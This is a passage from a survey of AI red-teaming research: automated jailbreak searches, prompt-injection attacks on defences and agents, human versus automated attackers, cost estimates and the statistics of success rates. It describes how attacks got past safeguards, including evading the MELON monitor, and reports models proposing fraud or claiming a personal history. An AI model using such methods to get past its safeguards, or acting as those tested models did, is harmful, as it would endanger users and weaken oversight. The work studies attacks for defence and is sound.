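That gain is weaker evidence for the search method than it seems. The researchers sent the existing prompts to every model unchanged, and some of the eight sets consist of plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. The AutoRISE prompts were included because they had already worked on some model. Their success rate also varied widely between models. It was 88 percent on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of a model that the search had attacked, but only 21 percent on Grok 4 and 3 percent on GPT-5.2. The prompts clearly transfer to some other models, but this comparison doesn't show whether AutoRISE would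 beat PAIR or TAP with equal effort on the same target.

A second run, against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, is a more interesting test of the idea. In the first run, three of the original nine techniques produced 90 percent of the successes. Against the stronger models, the original techniques stalled at 1 or 2 percent, and the agent devised two new ones that produced 97 percent of the successes. The resulting prompts succeeded 12.2 percent of the time on GPT-5.4, where no existing prompt set exceeded 1.4 percent, and 26.8 percent of the time on o4-mini, where the best existing set reached 11 percent. They weren't reliable, though, as only about 29 percent of the successes on GPT-5.4 recurred when the researchers sent the prompts again. The two runs together cost $116.

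STAR looks for new strategies in the activations of the attacking model. Liu and colleagues began with 100 strategies written by a language model, each in 100 paraphrases. For each strategy they trained a steering vector that made a small open model likely to write out the strategy in response to a general request for one. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A new strategy comes from a new vector,

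*v* = *μ* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ,

where *μ* is the average of the 100 vectors, the *c*'s are the directions, and each *w* is a random number that varies as much as the original vectors do along its direction. With *v* added to its activations, the model writes a strategy that may not be among the original 100. STAR never looks inside the target model.

A second component turns a strategy and a request into a finished prompt. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning with a judge that gives 3 points for a full answer, 2 for a partial one, 1 for a refusal and 0 for a reply that drifts from the original request. A refusal scores higher than a harmless answer to a different question, which discourages the attacker from watering down the request. On Llama-2-7B, the target during training, STAR succeeded on 77 percent of test questions, compared with 41 percent when the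 same kind of model, without this training, wrote prompts from a few examples.

The four rival methods were GPTFuzz, PAIR, RLbreaker and AutoDAN-Turbo, and the best of them reached 45 percent on Llama-2-7B. The lead on other targets was often small, such as 83 percent against 82 on GPT-4-Turbo and 89 against 86 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leads were much larger on a second benchmark, which rates how harmful the replies are.

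STAR's strategies were also more varied than AutoDAN-Turbo's: the average distance between pairs of strategies was 0.51 for STAR and 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo. That variety depends heavily on the starting set. When the researchers began with 20 strategies instead of 100, the average distance fell from 0.50 to 0.18 but the success rate barely changed (76 and 77 percent), so a tester could not have detected the much narrower search from the success rate alone.

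### Searching over kinds of question

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of ordinary questions that often lead to bad replies. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If many questions in a category lead to bad replies, real users will probably run into the problem even if none of them types a question that the researchers tried. A highly tuned prompt can also show that a model can fail, but no ordinary user may ever type anything like it. A fixed test set misses rare failures because it contains far fewer questions than a popular assistant receives.

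The work came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. It needs one model that writes categories and another that writes realistic questions within a category. The researchers trained both on 1.4 million public user queries, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had described each query by ten attributes, such as its topic, tone and format. They took 12 principles from Claude's constitution, among them that the assistant should not be sexist, encourage illegal behaviour or claim a personal history. For each principle they trained a scoring model *r*, which rates how badly a reply *y* to a question *x* violates it. The score of a category *c* is an average over *k* = 16 questions:

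*R*(*c*) = (1/*k*) × [*r*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + … + *r*(*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ)].

Two algorithms search for high-scoring categories. Category-Level RL trains the category writer by reinforcement learning without changing the question writer, so the questions stay natural and varied. Query-Category Iteration involves no training and instead keeps a small pool of the questions that have produced the worst replies so far. It asks a strong language model what these questions have in common and uses the answer as a new category. It then tries questions from that category, from versions with some of its attributes removed and from random categories, and adds the questions that get the worst replies to the pool.

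The baseline drew categories at random, which resembles waiting for real users to find the problem. Each method could send 102,400 questions to the target model. Reinforcement learning and the iterative method both beat random sampling in every comparison, across all 12 principles on Llama-3.1-8B and three of them on Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-Mini. For the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the best random category on GPT-4.1-Mini scored 1.46, compared with 10.9 for reinforcement learning and 10.1 for the iterative method. These scores have no natural unit, so they can't be read as rates of bad replies. The iterative method usually improved faster when few questions were allowed, and reinforcement learning often reached a slightly higher final score.

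With no restriction on the questions, many of the categories looked like deliberate jailbreaks. To find failures that an innocent user might meet, the researchers added a filter that gives the minimum score to any question that too openly invites a violation. They used this on seven models: the four above plus Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the results were surprising:

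- Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would come to rule or wipe out humanity when users asked in Chinese for a long timeline of future technology.
- GPT-4.1-Mini, asked for a list of prison survival items, recommended improvised blades and lockpicks, though it sometimes suggested mental resilience instead.
- Claude Opus 4.1 proposed insurance fraud and forged documents to users who wanted ideas for a car business in the grey market, which is unofficial but legal.
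- Claude 3.5 Haiku brought up "aggressive migrants" when Russian-speaking users asked about the drawbacks of Paris.
- Claude Sonnet 4, asked for an essay on the Spring Festival, reminisced about its childhood in China.

The numerical comparison with random sampling used scores without the filter, so it doesn't measure how much faster the algorithms find these innocent-looking failures. For those failures, the evidence consists of examples, which are still persuasive because anyone can see that a normal person might ask these questions.

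### Why searches repeat themselves

A search that learns from successful attacks tends to produce more of the same kind. Perez and colleagues' attacker kept returning to invisibility, and Liu and colleagues describe the same pattern in newer systems as strategy collapse. This repetition matters little to a tester who wants one working attack, but much more to a developer who wants to know the range of a model's failures or needs varied examples to train against.

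The simplest remedy is to tell the attacker not to repeat itself. *CART* (2026) instructs it not to reuse an organisation, job role or type of document from recent prompts unless it also changes several other things. Another remedy is to have the attacker write from different people's points of view. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), personas of red-teaming experts made the prompts more varied and raised the success rate by about 45 percent over the baseline. Personas of ordinary users also made the prompts more varied but lowered the success rate. A follow-up with the same name, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), reports higher success rates than the baselines while maintaining variety, and lets human testers write their own personas.

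In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on one narrow class of attack. When they trained the attacker against nine different defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and attacks that beat one defender often failed against the others.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank Capital One that builds variety into its choice of material. The system draws on a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics, which allows more than 8 trillion combinations of one request and two tactics. An earlier system, WildTeaming, picked combinations at random and gave them to an attacker model to work into a prompt. The new system learns which combinations to pick.

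In each trial, a small neural network estimates the likely reward *μ* of each of 500 random combinations, along with the uncertainty *σ* of that estimate. The search then draws a random number for each combination from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and passes the combination with the highest number to the attacker. A combination unlike anything tried before has a large *σ*, so it is sometimes chosen even when its estimated reward is mediocre. Combinations that have succeeded can't come up again, so the network has to apply what it learned to new ones.

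A single setting controls how much the new method explores new combinations or exploits those that have already worked. Over 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, random combination succeeded 8.8 percent of the time, a version of the method that favoured exploring succeeded 15.5 percent of the time, and an aggressive version that favoured exploiting succeeded 45.0 percent of the time. The exploring version succeeded with 1,321 different requests, compared with 864 for random combination, and its successful prompts were about as varied. The aggressive version succeeded with 1,052, but its prompts were more alike (an average similarity of 0.35 instead of 0.26). A developer who wants to find the weakest spots quickly might still prefer the aggressive version.

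The aggressive version succeeded on 93.4 percent of requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, when given up to 150 attempts at each against Llama-3-70B. Zymet and colleagues compare this with 67.2 percent for AutoDAN-Turbo and between 21 and 25 percent for PAIR, TAP and a version of GCG, using figures from an earlier paper. Their method can only recombine tactics that people have already recorded, and they acknowledge that AutoDAN-Turbo can discover its own.

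In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University (2026) question whether the attacker should start from particular requests, since developers can train against any fixed list. Their method gives the attacker only a policy, which describes a prohibited class of content, and has it write thousands of prompts in one pass. A judge then checks five replies to each prompt, and a prompt counts as a success only if all five are unsafe.

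The researchers measure three qualities besides the success rate. Coverage is the share of 14 policies for which more than a tenth of the prompts are distinct successes. Diversity is the average number of topic clusters among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy. Fidelity is the perplexity of real user messages (how poorly a language model predicts them) divided by that of the generated prompts. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show trade-offs between these qualities.

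| Version | Coverage | Success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Sampling with requests for new topics | 57.1% | 16.3% | 225.3 | 0.474 |
| Sampling steered towards real users' wording | 57.1% | 12.6% | 175.9 | 0.498 |
| Attacker trained on successful prompts | 92.9% | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Attacker trained on varied, natural successes | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

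Instructions and steering improved one quality at the expense of others. Training on successful prompts more than doubled the success rate but made the prompts less varied and less natural. When the researchers removed near-duplicates from the training data and added examples that favoured natural wording, the attacker did better than plain sampling on all four measures, although it succeeded less often than after training on successful prompts alone.

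Jailbreak-Zero also reports high success rates on HarmBench, at 99.5 percent for GPT-4o and 96.0 percent for Claude 3.5. A request counted as a success if any of 30 prompts worked, and those 30 were the best of 1,000 that the researchers had first tried on smaller open models.

Hu and colleagues conclude that, for a given amount of computing, writing many prompts at once can be better than revising a few. Wallace and colleagues instead fixed the number of queries to the target, and found that an attacker that revised its drafts beat one that made independent attempts. The two results are compatible because computing and queries are different limits. Hu and colleagues' method, Jailbreak-Zero, does most of its testing on stand-in models that take less computing to run, so it can discard weak prompts before querying the target. When prompts can be tested only on the target, revision makes better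 use of each query.

AutoRed, Diao and colleagues' system, also needs no starting list of requests. It gives the attacker descriptions of people, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and asks it to write harmful requests from their point of view. The researchers tested a first batch on six small models and trained another model, the verifier, to predict from a prompt alone how many of the six that prompt would defeat. The verifier then sorted a much larger batch, and the attacker rewrote the prompts with low ratings.

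One round of rewriting 50,000 prompts rated zero produced only 618 that the verifier predicted would defeat at least five of the six models. On GPT-4o, though, those rewritten prompts succeeded about 62 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the originals. AutoRed's hardest set, 820 prompts that the verifier predicted would defeat all six models, succeeded on 82 percent of attempts with GPT-4o and 44 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AutoRed's prompts were more varied than those of five other methods, and it had the highest success rate on seven of eight larger models. CodeChameleon did slightly better on the eighth, DeepSeek's chat model.

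### The cause of a failure

A successful search proves that a failure exists and that someone with the same access could trigger it. It seldom explains why the failure happens. For example, AutoRISE's agent writes a hypothesis in every cycle but tests it only by checking whether the score rises, and an edit can raise the score for some other reason.

AutoRed's results leave open why its prompts succeed. Diao and colleagues asked the larger models whether each prompt might lead to unsafe output. Llama3-70B recognised only 16 percent of the hardest prompts as risky. It may have missed the harm, or the prompts may have been milder than the judge rated them. GPT-4o recognised 70 percent of the same prompts as risky but gave harmful replies to 82 percent, so at least half of the prompts must have been ones it could identify as risky and still answered. Diao and colleagues suggest that the model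 notices an implicit risk when judging is its only task but loses track of it while composing an answer, though the prompts and replies cannot confirm this.

Developers can fix a failure without knowing its cause, but then they can't predict how well the fix will work against other attacks. Diao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B to refuse 2,000 of AutoRed's prompts, mixing ordinary questions into the training data. The success rate of the hardest AutoRed prompts fell from 70.4 to 0.4 percent. The success rate of another method, ReNeLLM, fell from 44.6 to 19.4 percent, and CodeChameleon's rose slightly, from 2.6 to 3.7 percent.

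Categories come closer than single prompts to explaining a failure, because a tester can remove one attribute at a time and see whether the bad replies stop. Questions about future technology were far more likely to produce talk of AI rule when written in Chinese and asking for a sequential list. Rahn and colleagues suspect that developers assemble training data from separate batches, and that models pick up accidental links between the language, format and content of each batch. Checking this would require the training data or the model's internals, and their search used neither.

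## Which approach finds more failures, and at what cost?

In the few experiments that tested different methods on the same targets, groups of skilled people usually found the most failures, followed by automated search and then fixed templates. The order varies by target, and each method finds some failures that the others miss. The number of failures found also depends heavily on the target. In July 2026, a collection of attacks succeeded hundreds of times against two leading models but never against two others.

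### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In the broadest of these experiments, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that these tests were weak because they used either fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose searches with little computing power. Neither method resembles an attacker who knows how the defence works and keeps trying.

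The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first was a gradient method, GCG. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The model had five tries per session and received the target's reply and a score after each one. In the third, a genetic search, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

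The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, and the table gives the best automated result for each. The figures for defences tested on AI agents are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a modified Llama model.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 95% |
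| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a classifier | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 94% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a filter from Google | 90% |
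| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 89% |

Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request masked, and treats any action that appears in both runs as caused by planted text. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, a search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time. When the attacker had the details of the design, the search found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

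Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the tasks, attacks and definition of success differ between defences. For example, RPO's 98 percent comes from reinforcement learning on harmful requests, and PIGuard's 71 percent from a genetic search on prompt injection. The experiment is still good evidence that a determined attacker can get past each of these defences.

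### A template, a search and a crowd

Part of the same work allows a direct comparison on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles messages, calendars and travel bookings, and an attacker plants text in the material the agent reads. The researchers ran both AgentDojo's own fixed template and their search on these tasks, allowing the search up to 800 queries per task.

Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the template succeeded 30 percent of the time, while the search succeeded 100 percent of the time and took a median of 13 queries to its first success. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded 75 percent of the time against the undefended model, with a median of 58 queries. The medians exclude tasks on which the search failed, so they understate the effort needed against a hard target.

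PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74 percent without a defence to 39 percent.

People and the search were both tested on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, as the researchers point out, because up to several hundred people worked on each combination and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search, so one run of the search did about as well as a strong individual.

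Human attackers appear much less successful when results are counted by submission. In every reported pairing of model and defence, at most 44 percent of submissions succeeded, and in more than half of the pairings fewer than 5 percent did. Many participants were beginners, and some may have submitted attempts by script, so an average over all of them is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

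Nasr and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on image classifiers, where simple algorithms found errors far more reliably than people could. Text is harder to search because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They tried many languages, encodings and disguises in their search, but didn't notice any completely new strategies.

### Conversations and single prompts

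An older study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024), found an even larger advantage for people. It tested experienced red-teamers at Scale AI and six automated attacks against four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, using 240 harmful requests. Up to three people worked on each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each, and reviewers checked their successes.

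| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, so they are less comparable with the human result than the other automated figures are. The human study's 537 successful conversations became a public dataset.

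The table also shows that methods find partly different failures. On DERTA, the six automated attacks together succeeded on nearly twice as many requests as the best one alone. CYGNET was easier than RR for people to break, but harder for the automated attacks. Li and colleagues also found that requests involving harassment or bullying were harder for the automated attacks than for people.

It is unclear how much of the gap was due to human skill, because people could hold a conversation while the automated attacks had to succeed with one message. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the rates. A later comparison, Cisco's *proprietary problems*, tried single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same 15 models. Its results show that extra turns can make a large difference but don't help against every model. With multi-turn attacks, success rates rose by more than 54 percentage points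 for both Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, rose from 2.19 to 11.16 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, and fell for all three versions of Amazon's Nova.

Human red-teaming takes a lot of time, and the time spent on successful attempts understates the total. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, the average successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence. They also used 43 biology questions to test a model that had undergone unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge. People recovered answers to 51.2 percent of the questions, while the automated attacks combined recovered 25.6 percent. A successful submission took 20.5 minutes on average, but the whole effort took 240 hours, or about 11 hours for each question recovered.

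### When plain requests work better

Optimising a prompt can also make it less effective. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested code agents, which write programs and run them. Its largest test had 810 risky tasks, such as deleting a protected file, where a script checked whether the file was gone. With the agent OpenCodeInterpreter, plain requests succeeded 55.5 percent of the time. Five jailbreak methods did worse, from 54.7 percent for GCG to 29.3 percent for AutoDAN.

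Guo and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what counts as a successful attack. A chatbot fails a test when it gives a harmful answer, but a code agent fails only when it produces a harmful program that works. A prompt that gets past the agent's refusal may also garble the task, so that the resulting program doesn't work.

Optimising prompts seems to help mainly when refusal is the main obstacle. The agent OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90 percent of plain requests for malicious software, and optimising the prompts with GCG raised the attack success rate from 9.4 to 35.6 percent. Another agent, ReAct, refused only 34 percent of the same plain requests, and GCG lowered the success rate from 65.6 to 59.4 percent. A team that tests an agent only with optimised prompts could therefore underestimate the risk from plain requests.

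RedCodeAgent, the researchers' own system, chooses among several of these methods, can get alternative code for the same operation, and receives the result of each attempt. It succeeded on 72.5 percent of the 810 tasks, including 82 on which every other method had failed. It had the advantage of up to 35 steps per task, but extra attempts alone don't seem to explain the result, since GCG's success rate rose only to 59.1 percent when it was allowed up to three tries.

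### The price of a jailbreak

A success rate doesn't measure how much effort the attacker needed, so FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 building blocks, such as personas, document formats and encodings, most of them adapted from public sources. They tested 1,000 random combinations on requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They call a combination a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75 percent of the requests in one area.

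The cost is roughly

price per attempt × combinations tried before one succeeds × attempts per combination.

An attacker can reduce the last factor by screening. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker tries each combination on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on about 100. In an invented example where an attempt costs 2 cents and three of 50 combinations survive the screen, the attacker makes about 685 attempts and spends about $14. Testing all 50 combinations in full would cost about $103. The full formula also raises the estimate when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate tricks.

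In July 2026 tests of four leading models, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. That figure is a lower bound set by the amount of testing. The same bound applies to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for biological threats, where random search found no universal jailbreak for them either.

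The dollar amounts depend on the formula used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyber requests at $24, while the fuller formula gives $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they count only the fees for using the model.

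The same project measured how much expertise adds. One experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations from the same building blocks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per combination tested, the expert found about 12 times as many failures as random choice on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly left out building blocks that contribute little. Both approaches did best in the same areas on the same models (a rank correlation of 0.93), and Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively but did not uncover new kinds. That may be partly because the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks and spread the attempts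 evenly over 23 basic strategies. Li and colleagues' red-teamers, who could say anything, did find a different pattern of weaknesses from the automated attacks.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much, so its result for the two strongest models covers only fixed attacks. GPT-5 Mini also resisted every attack that used AgentDojo's fixed template, but a search then found attacks that succeeded on three-quarters of the tasks.

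### Differences between developers

Other tests find similarly wide gaps. In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts about cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst performer, a model with downloadable weights, gave a harmful and usable answer to 44 percent of them. Every closed model stayed under 16 percent, and the two best stayed under 1 percent. The low figures are weaker evidence than the high one, because a fixed list can miss prompts that would have succeeded.

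Oathout and colleagues also argue that a count of failures needs a measure of severity. Their graders score what the user asked for and how much the reply would help an attacker. They rate a working scanner written by the model as a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but as a critical one if the user named a victim.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the expert time needed to jailbreak some models had grown from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. His team still broke every system it tested. More capable models weren't much harder to break, since capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies credits the improvement to investment in safeguards.

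Rankings can change quickly when a developer releases a new model. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 93.08 and Grok 4.3 a 16.25. A later version of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* placed Grok 4.7 third, with 93.31. F5 Labs uses its own attacks and scoring, so these results don't show how Grok 4.7 would do on FAR.AI's test. They do suggest that the July result for Grok 4.5 may not describe its successor.

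### The supply of skilled people

Gray Swan's Arena is a public platform where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. Kahn (2026) interviewed the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. In the first competition, in September 2024, contestants often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but contestants could usually break them within about a day.

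Models have since become much more robust, and most targets are now agents, which take more technical skill to attack. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest competition so far, on prompt injection against agents, with $300,000 in prizes. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The Arena's community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep members engaged. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

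## What does an attack success rate prove?

People usually want an attack success rate to support a larger claim, such as that one model is safer than another or that a new attack beats an old one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that published rates often can't support such claims.

### What the rate estimates

The Microsoft researchers start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40 percent on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is using them to estimate survival rates among other patients, which nobody has observed. That conclusion would not be justified if the trial had measured survival after two years for one treatment and three for the other, no matter how many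 patients took part.

An attack success rate is also an estimate of an unobserved probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds. A threat model has to define that probability. Chouldechova and colleagues' version specifies the attacker's access and resources, which replies count as failures, and which harmful requests an attacker is likely to make. The tester also has to decide how to combine several attempts at one request into a single result.

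Two testers could each publish an attack success rate for the assistant that guards the password *heron*, but measure different things. One might estimate the chance that a customer gets the word within fifty messages. The other might estimate the chance that a sender who has a copy of the model to practise on gets it with a single message.

On this account, a comparison is sound if the two quantities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own quantity accurately. Running the same procedure on both models doesn't guarantee accurate rates, because the procedure may work less well on one of them. An identical procedure isn't always necessary, either. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the same definition of toxic speech.

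### Fifty tries against one

A comparison easily fails the first condition when one attack gets more tries than the other. Generation Exploitation, an attack from 2023, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. Its developers reported success on 89 percent of requests against a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31 percent for GCG. But they generated 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and had a classifier pick the most harmful one, while GCG got only one reply per request.

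If every try succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

An attack that works 2 percent of the time has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). At 1 percent per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment to find out how much of the gain came from the settings rather than the extra tries. They used the same 100 harmful requests and drew 49 replies to each under every setting. With the 13-billion-parameter chat model, a single try succeeded about 20 percent of the time under almost every setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

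The success rates for individual requests explain the difference. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-try average. Over 49 tries, though, the requests that had risen from practically zero became likely to succeed at least once. The settings therefore helped mainly in combination with retries. With the smaller 7-billion-parameter model, the single-try rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings also helped without retries.

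The researchers then examined a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which had given each jailbreak about 50 tries but the plain requests only one. They sent its 160 plain requests to the 7-billion-parameter model 50 times each, at a very high temperature. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88 percent on this model, and most of the others were below 60 percent. A jailbreak given 50 tries should therefore be compared with plain requests that also get 50 tries. Because different judges scored the two sets of results, we can't conclude that plain repetition beats most jailbreaks.

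Repeated sampling can also produce successes at an ordinary temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model. With one reply per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 replies per request, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases found a success for every request, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions found one for 50 percent. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42 percent. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Even at 42 percent, a refusal on the first try is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing over 100 tries.

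The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. On Vicuna, an older open model, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, a template of nested science-fiction scenes, with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request. When DeepInception got one reply per request and rewriting got up to 25, DeepInception's success rate was 32 percent and rewriting's was 64 percent. When both got at most five replies, DeepInception's rate was 66 percent and rewriting's was 16 percent. The second test also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

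A tester can reasonably make many attempts if real attackers would make that many. The tester needs to state the number of attempts and, ideally, show how the success rate rises with it. Timm and colleagues instead convert the attempts into a price.

### When requests differ

The retry formula needs a separate *p* for each request, and published results usually give only an average. Suppose the average is 2 percent. If every request has a 2 percent chance, 50 tries per request succeed on about 64 percent of requests. If a tenth of the requests have a 20 percent chance and the rest have none, the average is still 2 percent, but 50 tries per request succeed on only about 10 percent.

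Single-attempt figures for current models leave the same uncertainty. Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4 percent. If each request were tried 50 times independently, anywhere from 1.4 percent to about 51 percent of requests could succeed at least once, depending on how evenly the chance of success is spread across requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how the chances of a successful attack vary on 159 harmful requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts would therefore have been wrong for an attacker who makes fifteen attempts.

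They also tried to predict success after 1,000 tries from the results of the first 100. The obvious method estimates *p* separately for each request and puts it into the formula. It missed by 12 percentage points on average and was never too high, because a request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero, and the formula then predicts that it will never succeed. Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the requests' chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. For large *N*, this gives

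success rate after *N* tries ≈ 1 − *C* × *N*^(−*α*),

where *C* and *α* depend on the shape of the curve. A larger *α* means that the share of unbroken requests shrinks faster. Using the measured rate after 100 tries and the fitted *α*, they reduced the average error to 1.7 points. For the random-letter attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the measured rate after 1,000 tries was 92.6 percent, the obvious method predicted 77.2 percent and the fitted curve 89.4 percent.

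These predictions are about successes reported by a judge. Each retry gives the attacker another chance to succeed, but it also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies at random, it will report a success on 39.5 percent of requests after 50 tries, even if no attack ever worked.

### When most reported successes are false

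Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They show that such results are to be expected when real successes are rare. Suppose 5 percent of attempts truly succeed, and the judge catches 90 percent of successes but wrongly flags 30 percent of failures. They consider these error rates roughly typical of simple judges that look for agreeable openings or numbered lists. In 1,000 attempts, the results would be:

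| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Attack failed | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 330 reported successes are real, or about 14 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

share of reported successes that are real = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.14.

The tester would publish a success rate of 33 percent, more than six times the true one. More generally, if *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then on average

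reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

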